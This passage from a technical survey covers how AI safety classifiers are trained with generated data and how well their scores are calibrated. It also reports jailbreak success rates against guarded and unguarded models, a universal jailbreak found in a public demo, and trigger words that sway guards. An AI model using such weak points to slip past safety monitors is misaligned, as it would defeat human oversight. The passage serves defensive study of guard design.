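Markov and colleagues had trouble finding public data on self-harm and extremely graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write their first examples. For self-harm, they used a template that specified the narrator, the kind of text and the writing level, with random details to vary the results. In one prompt, they asked for an online forum post that mentioned a camera and avoided the phrase "self-harm". For categories that stayed rare, they later put known violations into the prompt, generated similar texts and sent those to labellers.

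They used simpler templates to correct a bias in an early classifier, which labelled the words "black women" as hateful. They filled sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. To classify both correctly, the classifier has to recognize the combination of a group and an insult. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

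Adding a much larger set of generated examples, twice the size of the existing labelled set, lowered performance. Its labels came from the prompts used to generate it, without human review. Markov and colleagues suspect that the noise hurt because they already had a lot of good data, whereas earlier studies that found a benefit often had only a handful of labels. Unreviewed examples may therefore still help a developer who has almost no labelled data.

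The table shows AUPRC on OpenAI's production traffic as the team added more labelled data, with and without a method called domain adaptation.

| Labelled training data | Adaptation | Hate | Harassment | Self-harm | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | No | 0.417 | 0.258 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| Same | Yes | 0.491 | 0.369 | 0.281 | 0.453 |
| Plus 69,000 synthetic examples | No | 0.551 | 0.326 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
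| Same | Yes | 0.476 | 0.356 | 0.296 | 0.507 |
| Plus 60,000 production samples | No | 0.843 | 0.453 | 0.621 | 0.443 |
| Same | Yes | 0.818 | 0.482 | 0.632 | 0.533 |

Without adaptation, labelled production samples improved every category in the table more than the synthetic examples did. They improved the result for hate by 0.292, compared with 0.134 for a slightly larger number of synthetic examples. The synthetic set seems to have been mostly about hate, which would explain why it barely helped with self-harm and made the classifier worse at graphic violence. The team didn't report a run with production samples but no synthetic ones, so it isn't clear whether the synthetic examples still helped once the production samples were added.

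Domain adaptation tries to make up for differences between public data and production traffic without labelling the traffic. OpenAI's public examples were usually short and often came from sites such as Twitter, and one early classifier gave high hate scores to anything containing "#". To discourage such shortcuts, the team added a second network, a critic, that turns the classifier's internal representation of a text into a single number. The critic learns to maximize

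D = |average output on public texts − average output on production texts|,

while the rest of the network learns to minimize its classification loss plus 0.01 × D. This pushes the classifier towards features that appear in both kinds of text, such as a threat, and away from hashtags. Using 100,000 unlabelled production texts, adaptation raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281 when all the labels came from public data. Once the training set included labelled production samples, the gain was only from 0.621 to 0.632, and hate got slightly worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that the network couldn't find one representation that worked very well for both kinds of text.

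### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In 2022, OpenAI used generated text to fill gaps in its data. In 2025, Anthropic used it for all the harmful training examples for a pair of guards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden classes of content. In their main experiment, the forbidden classes concerned chemical weapons. The allowed classes included school chemistry, unrelated topics such as gardening, and harmful subjects outside the guards' scope, such as making a fake ID. Some allowed entries used words from the forbidden list in a harmless sense, such as a "release system" for a computer program.

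The team turned the list into training data in four steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote prompts covering the classes on both lists.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out any accidental refusals.
3. The team multiplied the examples by translating and rewording them, changing the chatbot's standing instructions, and adding known jailbreak styles.
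4. They added harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors, then trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs.

The output classifier gives a score after every token, but each answer in its training data has only one label, harmful or harmless. The main part of the loss is the standard loss for a yes-or-no label, summed over all tokens, so the classifier learns to predict from each partial answer whether the complete one will be harmful. In use, a single score above the threshold permanently stops the answer. During training, the team therefore gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far. A brief spike in the middle of a harmless answer then adds to the loss at every later token, which is appropriate if the spike would have cut the answer off.

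Training on examples from the allowed list improved attack detection by over 40%, even though they contained nothing the classifier was supposed to catch. Without them, the classifier probably gives harmless questions higher scores, so the operator has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, and more attacks get through.

The quality of generated attacks also mattered. Sharma and colleagues had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. These improved the prototype, but the team left them out of the later classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden classes. They recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training.

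#### How well the classifiers worked

Without the classifiers, 86% of attack prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's summary of the research reports that 4.4% of 10,000 generated prompts succeeded when the classifiers were in use. The paper puts the rate below 5% and describes a held-out set of 5,681 attacks, which used techniques that were not in the training data.

The test set left out prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the 86% is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary attack works. The team also tested a sample of prompts that people had written while attacking the prototype. About 14% of these succeeded against the model alone and 0.5% against the model with the prototype's classifiers.

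The later classifiers led to 19 more refusals in 5,000 random conversations from Claude's traffic, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. They increased computation by 23.7%. The effect on refusals was larger in a sample of users' chemistry questions, where the classifiers blocked another 3.4% that the model itself hadn't refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of questions in a graduate-level chemistry test, compared with 1.5% in an easier one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

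Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's traffic, so this result is weak evidence about a guard that people could use. In a week-long public demo in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak.

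### Letting the classifier guide generation

A language model asked for unsafe texts may write mostly about common situations and neglect rare ones. In *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) used active learning to choose what the model should write about. Their classifier sorted Reddit posts into one harmless category and five sensitive ones, including self-harm and emergencies.

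They clustered a pool of about 11,000 posts and, as in D-CALM, took the most uncertain ones from each cluster. A person labelled each post, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variations of it meant to keep the same label. After five rounds, they had 100 labelled posts and 500 variations. The table shows the average F1 over the six categories for a classifier based on the encoder RoBERTa.

| How they chose the posts | Without variations | With variations |
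|---|---|---|
| At random | 64.2 | 67.2 |
| Most uncertain in each cluster | 64.3 | 71.6 |

Choosing posts this way helped RoBERTa only when combined with generated variations. With those variations, it beat random selection for four of the five encoders tested. It also found five emergency posts, while random selection found two. However, the average F1 gives emergencies the same weight as every other category, and the test set contained only 82 emergency posts.

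Variations can also change the meaning of the original. In one published example, "Feeling depressed again" becomes "Struggling with self-destructive thoughts". The second is a much more explicit sign of self-harm, so training on it does little to help the classifier recognize the first.

Later developers also generated examples where a classifier was weak, though often for whole classes of content instead of single posts. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding classes of allowed content that a previous classifier had tended to block, then retraining. Shieldstral's developers generated texts that broke one rule but not a neighbouring one. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes Anthropic's 2026 version, still lists examples aimed at the boundary between allowed and disallowed content as future work.

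### What generated examples can't supply

A generated dataset can't show how common violations are, because its developer decides how many to include. In Redwood's experiment, 2.4% of snippets were injurious in a test set collected without looking for injuries, compared with 10% in the initial training set and 21–62% in the sets made by attacking the classifier. Only the 2.4% figure estimates how often the story generator produced an injury. Without that estimate, a developer can't calculate a guard's precision in use. Anthropic had to use real conversations to measure the effect on refusals.

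Real users also write differently from models and templates. Somebody in distress might send half a sentence full of typos, or mention the distress in passing in a long message about work. Developers can prompt a model to include spelling mistakes, as OpenAI did, but they have to guess which ones people make and what else people write about. If the unsafe examples all come from a model and the safe ones all come from people, the classifier may learn to recognize the model's style. Generating both kinds, as Anthropic did, makes this less likely.

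The hardest gap to notice is a harm that whoever wrote the list of forbidden classes didn't think of. A model given that list will write examples for the classes on it, and a test set generated from the same list won't reveal the omission. People trying to fool the classifier can find unexpected wordings, but they usually attack the harms they have been asked about. User complaints and random samples of real traffic can reveal other harms, but only after the product is in use.

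## Calibration: what a guard's score should mean and how far guards fall short

An operator would like to treat a guard's score as a probability, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation. A guard whose scores work this way is calibrated.

The formal definition uses the guard's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own verdict. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.9 produces the verdict "unsafe" with confidence 0.9, and a score of 0.1 produces the verdict "safe", also with confidence 0.9. Liu and colleagues call a guard perfectly calibrated if, for every value p,

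P(the verdict is correct | confidence = p) = p.

Of 1,000 verdicts that a guard gives with confidence 0.9, about 900 should be correct. The guard is overconfident if only 800 are correct and underconfident if 980 are.

A guard's calibration depends on the texts used to measure it. Suppose half the texts in a benchmark are unsafe, and 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are violations. If 1% of the operator's traffic is unsafe, and the safe and unsafe texts otherwise resemble those in the benchmark, about 8% of the traffic that scores 0.9 will be violations.

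### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Two guards can give identical verdicts and differ in calibration. If both are right 90% of the time, a guard whose confidence is 0.9 on every text is calibrated, and one whose confidence is always 0.99 is overconfident. Calibration alone doesn't make a guard useful. On a test set that is half unsafe, a guard that scores every text 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate safe texts from unsafe ones.

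AUPRC measures ranking, the ability to give unsafe texts higher scores than safe ones. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 12 existing guards on both ranking and calibration. The table shows three of them on ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' messages to a chatbot. The last column gives expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of miscalibration, where lower is better. All figures are percentages.

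| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 63.7 | 30.2 | 4.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 89.8 | 68.9 | 12.0 |

Qwen3Guard ranked the messages far better than the other two but had the worst calibration. ShieldGemma had the best calibration but the lowest F1, presumably because most of the messages are harmless and a guard that gives low scores is usually right.

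### How to calculate expected calibration error

Nobody can check the definition for every exact value of p, because few texts share exactly the same confidence. ECE groups verdicts with similar confidence into bins, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total.

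Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts that fall into two bins. In the first, 800 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.97, but only 85% are correct. In the second, 200 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.65, and 60% are correct. The ECE is

0.8 × |0.85 − 0.97| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.65| = 0.096 + 0.010 = 0.106,

or 10.6%. Nearly all of it comes from the first bin, where the guard is most confident.

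ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the guard could have the same ECE if it were underconfident. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because chance produces some gap in every bin and these gaps can't cancel.

### How a useless guard can have an ECE of zero

Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and a guard labels every output safe with a confidence of 0.999. It is right on 9,990 of them, so its accuracy is also 0.999. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore zero, even though it misses all 10 unsafe outputs.

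A second guard scores the ten unsafe outputs at 0.9 and the safe ones at 0.001, so it classifies everything correctly. Its ECE is about 0.0011, slightly worse than the useless guard's, because it is right more often than its confidence implies. The table compares the two guards on other measures.

| Measure | Passes everything | Catches all ten |
|---|---|---|
| ECE on all outputs | 0 | 0.0011 |
| ECE on the unsafe outputs only | 0.999 | 0.1 |
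| Brier score | 0.0010 | 0.000011 |
| Errors above 90% confidence, as a share of all outputs | 0.1% | 0% |
| The same errors, as a share of unsafe outputs | 100% | 0% |

The Brier score is the average of (s − y)², where s is the score and y is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. It depends on how well a guard separates the two classes as well as on its calibration, so the second guard does about 90 times better. But both values look excellent on their own, as does an error rate of 0.1%, so an operator has to look at the unsafe outputs separately when violations are rare.

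*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures expected calibration error (ECE) separately on harmful and harmless items for general language models that act as moderators. It uses about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. Its ECE was 3.0% on harmful items but 73.0% on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless items.

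These per-class figures reflect which kind of error a model makes more than how well its scores are calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated guard can have a high ECE within each class. Suppose such a guard gives 100 texts a score of 0.7, and 70 of them are unsafe. Its verdict of "unsafe" is correct for those 70, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. The verdict is wrong for the 30 safe texts, and the gap is 0.7.

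ECE can also miss errors when scores are all too high or all too low. Suppose 100 texts score 0.9 and 80 of them are unsafe, while another 100 score 0.1 and none are unsafe. Every score is 10 points too high. But all 200 verdicts have a confidence of 0.9, and 180 of them (90%) are correct, so the ECE is zero. Grouping the texts by their score for "unsafe" instead of by confidence would reveal the error. Some researchers calculate ECE that way, so two published figures may not measure the same thing.

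#### Confident mistakes

When a guard is wrong with a confidence of 0.55, the score at least indicates uncertainty. Lek and colleagues therefore also measure the share of all items that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard's ranking was better on average than that of their own new guard, but it made such errors at a substantially higher rate.

They also report negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the guard gave to the correct label. Because −log(p) has no upper limit, a few mistakes made with near certainty can dominate the average. A guard that always gives 0.5 gets 0.69. Llama Guard 4 did much worse, averaging 1.69 over the seven datasets, although its ECE (12.7%) and Brier score (0.127) were ordinary for the guards tested. Some of its wrong verdicts must have had a confidence extremely close to 1.

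### The first broad measurements

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of guards' calibration, covering nine guards and 12 public datasets. The table shows ECE for five of the guards, with the lowest and highest results on individual datasets in brackets. MD-Judge and HarmBench-Llama judge only answers.

| Guard | Average ECE on prompts | Average ECE on answers |
|---|---|---|
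| WildGuard | 14.4% (4.4–33.8) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6–33.4) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3) |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0–68.1) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1) |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% (7.7–17.7) |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0% (15.1–52.5) |

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts and MD-Judge the lowest on answers. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor, so even these two are poorly calibrated by that standard. They also plotted the confidences of four guards on one set of prompts. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%.

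The range of a guard's expected calibration error (ECE) across datasets matters more to an operator than the average. Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests. When every item is harmful, a confident guard's ECE is close to its miss rate, so Llama Guard probably passed most of the HarmBench requests with high confidence.

#### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar answers

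Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreak prompts and the answers those prompts produced. ECE was generally higher on the prompts than on the answers, perhaps because jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text. On the prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

Overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of that 34.9%, because an F1 of 92.8% implies that at least 86.6% of the verdicts were correct, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. If the 34.9% and the F1 are both right, more than 20 points must come from verdicts that were correct more often than their confidence implied. In that case, a guard with a threshold of 0.9 could miss attacks that it would catch at 0.5.

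Calibration also depended on which model had written the answer. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on answers by Llama 2 to 49.4% on answers by Solar, another open model, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Llama Guard had its best ECE but its worst F1, 44.4%, on Llama 2's answers, so a developer who compared only ECE would have concluded that it worked best on those answers.

### Measurements from 2026

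Newer guards give better verdicts, but their scores are not reliably better calibrated. Lek and colleagues averaged ECE over three sets of prompts, three sets of answers and one set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, had the lowest average of the 12 existing guards, 9.5%, followed by WildGuard with 10.9%. The largest Qwen3Guard, from 2025, averaged 13.8%, and the smaller Granite Guardian averaged 25.8%. Their own guard averaged slightly less than any of these, 8.8%.

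Hu reports similar figures. Four dedicated guards had an average expected calibration error of about 13% on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data, compared with 20.5% for six general models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%.

For the general models, Hu compared two measures of confidence: the probability of the answer token, and a confidence rating from 1 to 10 that the model wrote when prompted. The written rating was better calibrated for all six models, but the token probability was better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. The token probability is therefore the better choice for an operator who wants to send the most doubtful cases to a person.

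#### The same guard in different tests

Llama Guard 3 seems to be poorly calibrated on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 32.3%, and Lek and colleagues measured 26.6%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports 23–25% even after extra training to make the guard more robust.

Results for Qwen3Guard are less consistent. Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for its smallest version on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while Pham and colleagues measured 4.5%. On ToxicChat, they measured 15.5% and 6.3% respectively. Lek and colleagues ran the guard in strict mode, which treats its "controversial" class as unsafe, and both datasets have permissive labels. Pham and colleagues probably used a different mapping, since they also report much higher F1 scores. If so, most of the apparent calibration error that Lek and colleagues measured on OpenAI's dataset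 came from applying a stricter policy than the labellers did.

#### Guards that reason first

A guard that writes out its reasoning can lose most of the information in its score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. The written reasoning probably almost determines the verdict token, so the score reflects how clearly the reasoning ended rather than how doubtful the case was. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall. The paper's own guard, which gives only a label, had an ECE of 4.3%.

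#### Unfamiliar formats

Guards can also be badly calibrated on input other than ordinary prompts and answers. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues published tests of six public guards on ATBench, which contains records of agents using tools, and on two policy benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. The table shows ECE in percent.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
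| Llama Guard 3 | 38.9 | 32.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 35.0 | 37.6 | 15.4 |
| AgentDoG, made for agents | 33.6 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 45.0 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| DynaGuard | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.4 |

Every guard has an ECE above 30% on at least one benchmark. For comparison, the small Qwen3Guard's ECE in the same study was between 2.1% and 9.3% on eight sets of ordinary prompts and answers. A guard that called everything safe with complete certainty would have an ECE of 50% on a benchmark where half the examples are unsafe. The small Qwen3Guard came close to that on ATBench, with an ECE of 49.2% and an F1 of 9.8%.

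Training on the right format doesn't guarantee good calibration. AgentDoG had the highest F1 of the six on ATBench, 71.1%, but its ECE there was 33.6%. An operator who starts sending agent records to a guard, even one made for agents, can't assume that a confidence of 0.95 means what it did on chat messages.

### What is the score a probability of?

All these measurements compare scores with a single label for each item. When raters split six to four over an item, that label could be the majority's verdict, one rater's or an expert's, and the score means something different in each case.

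Suppose ten raters judge each of 100 texts, and every text gets six votes for "unsafe" and four for "safe". Experts then apply the policy and find that 90 of the 100 texts break it. The table shows the calibration error of three guards, each of which gives a single score to all 100 texts.

| Guard's score | Against the majority label | Against the share of raters | Against the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
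| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each guard is perfectly calibrated to one target and wrong by at least 10 points on the other two. More data wouldn't settle which guard is best, because their scores estimate different things.

The number of raters changes the target for calibration. Suppose six out of ten raters consider each text in a set "unsafe". If a project takes one rater's label for each text, 60% of the labels will be "unsafe" on average. If it takes the majority label of all ten, every label will be "unsafe". A guard calibrated to one set of labels would look miscalibrated on the other, although the texts and the raters' opinions are the same.

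A guard's expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on whose labels it is measured against. On the chatbot conversations that Aroyo and colleagues collected, the crowd's majority disagreed with Google's safety experts 34% of the time. A guard that gave every conversation a score of 0 or 1 matching the crowd's majority label would have an ECE of zero against those labels and 34% against the experts' labels.

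#### Measuring calibration against the raters

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that ECE can be very poor for a model that represents disagreement correctly. The paper used a dataset with 100 votes per item on whether one sentence follows from another. An artificial classifier that reproduced the vote shares exactly had an accuracy of 100% against the majority label but an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier, had an accuracy of 74% and a better ECE of 0.14.

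They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the raters' vote shares on each item. With two labels, their main measure is |s − q|, where s is the score and q is the share of raters who said "unsafe". On the three-label version, the artificial classifier's error was zero and RoBERTa's averaged 0.26. A standard correction reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced its distance from the raters only from 0.26 to 0.22, so most of the improvement in ECE didn't bring the model closer to what people thought. The dataset contains items chosen because earlier raters had disagreed, so the effect would be smaller on a safety dataset with mostly clear cases.

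*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the bins of ECE but compares the average score in each bin with the average share of raters who called the items unsafe, instead of the share of items labeled "unsafe". In the paper's simulation, a model that matched the true probabilities exactly had zero error by this measure. Its ordinary ECE, measured against labels made by rounding those probabilities to 0 or 1, stayed at about 0.115 whether the sample had 500 items or 10,000.

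Leznik also argues that ordinary ECE favours overconfident models when each label is a random draw from the true probability, but this is too strong. With enough such labels, a model that gives the right probabilities has an ECE near zero, as he acknowledges elsewhere. Error that persists with more labels comes from rounding the true probability to a single label, as a majority vote does.

Averaging within bins can also hide errors on individual texts here. If 20% of raters object to one text and 100% object to another, a guard that scores both texts 0.6 has no error by Leznik's measure, because the two rates average 0.6. The guard is off by 0.4 on each text by the measure of Baan and colleagues.

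#### Choosing a target

An operator who enforces a written policy needs scores calibrated to the verdicts of whoever interprets that policy. The share of raters who judge an answer unsafe is more useful for predicting how many users would object to it. A majority label is cheap and widely available, but it doesn't help an operator decide which contested texts to send for review.

Calibrating to the share of raters who object to a text also requires more votes than most safety datasets have. If 60% of all possible raters would object, the share among ten randomly chosen raters will typically be off by about 15 points, and the share among 100 by about five.

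## Why scores are miscalibrated and what corrects them

A guard's scores can be wrong for several reasons, even after an operator has decided whose labels they should match. Training rewards extreme scores, guards rely on trigger words, live content differs from training content, and violations usually make up a far larger share of training data than of live traffic.

### Training that rewards extreme scores

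Most guards learn to predict a single label token. If the right label for a training text is "unsafe", the loss is −log s, where s is the score. The loss is 0.13 at a score of 0.88, 0.02 at 0.98 and 0.002 at 0.998. Once a guard classifies its training texts correctly, more training can still reduce the loss by pushing scores towards 0 and 1, without improving any verdict. The guard then also gives scores near 0 and 1 to new texts, including some that it gets wrong.

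With unlimited data, this loss would be lowest when the scores equalled the true probabilities. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee calibrated scores, because large networks can become overconfident during training.

Lek and colleagues argue that training on one label token has another drawback. Any feature that separates safe from unsafe training texts is enough to predict the token correctly, so training does little to make the guard use the rest of the text.

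### Trigger words

OpenAI's 2022 training data had 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", and 17 of them were hateful. Markov and colleagues suspect this is why their classifier could label the phrase alone as hate. To find similar cases, they removed tokens from training texts until the score fell below 0.8. The average text shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the classifier mostly relied on sensible words, although 16 characters rarely show whether the writer is making a threat or quoting one.

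A single word can change a guard's verdict. When Liu and colleagues changed the whole message from a space to the word "unsafe", Llama Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%. WildGuard's fell only from 99.5% to 92.0%.

Lek and colleagues gave several guards a growing portion of each prompt, adding a tenth at a time. The scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a fragment such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving the fragment could reverse the verdict. They also tested harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on language models. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Its average confidence in these mistakes was only 61–71%, so trigger words don't always produce extreme scores.

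### Unfamiliar content

A guard's confidence may also be unreliable on text unlike its training data. Markov and colleagues found that prompts in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer than public examples and contained sample questions and answers for the model to imitate.

Liu and colleagues tested whether prompt length explained why guards were so badly calibrated on jailbreak prompts, and it didn't seem to. Llama Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 68.4% on the shortest prompts and 66.2% on the longest, and Llama Guard 3 had a lower ECE on the longest (33.4%) than on the shortest (49.6%).

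A second model trained to check the guard can also be miscalibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. On datasets outside their training data, even the best combination of estimator and guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 20.6%. The estimates were still good at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones, so unfamiliar content can make the probabilities inaccurate while leaving their order mostly intact.

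### Training data with too many violations

Developers add violations to their training data. About 40% of the samples that OpenAI chose with active learning were unsafe, compared with 3.4% of random traffic. A guard trained on data that is 40% unsafe may score traffic as if violations were that common, which would make its scores too high.

Bayes' rule shows how to correct this. If π is the share of texts that are unsafe, a calibrated score s satisfies

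s / (1 − s) = [P(text | unsafe) / P(text | safe)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The left side is the odds that the text is unsafe. The first factor on the right depends on the text, and the second, the prior odds, depends only on how common violations are. To correct a score for live traffic, the operator multiplies its odds by the ratio of the live prior odds to the training prior odds:

corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × [π_live / (1 − π_live)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)].

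A score of 0.90 means odds of 9. The prior odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 in training and 0.034/0.966 = 0.0352 in traffic, so the traffic odds are 0.0528 times the training odds. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0528 = 0.475, which gives a probability of 0.475/1.475, or about 0.32.

| Guard's score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |

An operator who wants to flag only texts that are more likely than not to be unsafe would therefore need a threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.5.

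The corrected score is only as accurate as the estimate of the live share. If people label 1,000 random texts and find 34 violations, the true share could plausibly be between 2.4% and 4.7%, so a raw score of 0.90 could be corrected to anything from 0.25 to 0.40. The share also depends on which texts the operator counts. Markov and colleagues report that self-harm made up 0.04% of sampled user prompts but 0.09% of the random samples in their active learning experiment.

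#### When this correction is wrong

The correction assumes that training data and traffic have different shares of safe and unsafe texts but the same mix of content within each class. This would be true if a developer took random traffic, kept every violation and discarded safe texts at random until 40% of the remaining texts were unsafe. Active selection instead picks texts by their scores, so the safe texts it keeps are mostly ones that look suspicious.

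Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are stories containing threats, and 100 of the 200 break the policy. The current classifier scores them all near 0.5, so the developer has people label every one. The share of these stories that is unsafe is half in both the training data and the traffic, so a guard that learns to score them 0.5 is right, and the correction would wrongly lower their scores to 0.05.

This correction would be unnecessary in principle if a developer chose all the training texts by their scores, because that selection would change how often each kind of text appears without changing what share of each kind is unsafe. Real training sets also include public and generated examples, so neither the raw score nor the corrected one is reliable. The operator still needs a labelled random sample of live traffic to check what share of texts scoring around 0.9 are violations.

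Training on too many violations also can't explain why many guards miss so much unsafe content. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 missed 46.0% of the unsafe answers in BeaverTails but wrongly flagged only 4.0% of the safe ones. Lowering its scores would make it miss more unsafe answers.

### Corrections after training

Anyone who can read a guard's logits can adjust its scores without retraining it. Liu and colleagues tested three methods: temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration. The table shows each as a change to z = log(s / (1 − s)), the logit of the score s. T is a positive number, z_blank is the guard's logit for a blank input and m is its average score over a batch of texts. The last column shows what a score of 0.90 becomes under the assumptions in brackets.

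| Method | Corrected logit | Data needed | 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for prevalence | z + log(ratio of prior odds) | The share of violations in training and in traffic | 0.32 (40% and 3.4%) |
| Temperature scaling | z / T | Labelled examples | 0.75 (T = 2) |
| Contextual calibration | z − z_blank | One blank input | 0.99 (Llama Guard 3 on prompts) |
| Batch calibration | z − log(m / (1 − m)) | A batch of unlabelled texts | 0.996 (m = 0.034) |

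#### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a temperature T. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, which helps an overconfident guard, and a T below 1 moves them away from 0.5. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples.

Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of texts, and a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no verdict changes at that threshold. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), it roughly halved the expected calibration error of two prompt-injection detectors, from about 1.1% to 0.5%. But the detectors still wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of a set of difficult harmless inputs.

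Temperature scaling also cannot correct for a change in prevalence, which requires adding a constant to the logit. Platt scaling can both rescale the logit and add a constant. It replaces the logit z with az + b, where the developer fits a and b to labelled examples. It seems the better choice for an operator with a labelled random sample of traffic, although the estimate of b will be imprecise if the sample contains only a few dozen violations.

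Temperature scaling works best when the labelled examples resemble the texts that the guard will judge. Hu pooled the items from seven benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on half of them and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for six general models. Liu and colleagues ran a harder test by fitting the temperature on XSTest and using it on every other dataset. For Llama Guard 3, this hardly changed the ECE on WildGuard's test prompts (20.5% to 20.4%), but fitting the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered it to 16.4%.

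#### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration tries to remove a guard's default preference for one label. The operator runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a space, and records the probabilities b_unsafe and b_safe. The corrected score is

(s / b_unsafe) / (s / b_unsafe + (1 − s) / b_safe).

Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. Dividing each label's probability by its blank-prompt probability multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 90.5/9.5, or about 9.5. This raises an unsafe score of 0.20 to 0.70 after rescaling, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

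The method needs no labels, but a preference for "safe" on blank input isn't necessarily a fault, since a blank prompt is safe. Removing the preference raises the guard's estimate that any prompt is unsafe. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies its odds of "unsafe" by about 200. This raised its ECE from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are unsafe, and lowered it from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's prompts, which are all harmful.

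#### Batch calibration

Batch calibration replaces the blank input with real texts. The operator averages the guard's probabilities over M unlabelled texts,

b_unsafe = (1/M) × Σ sᵢ, with b_safe = 1 − b_unsafe,

and then applies the same formula as in contextual calibration.

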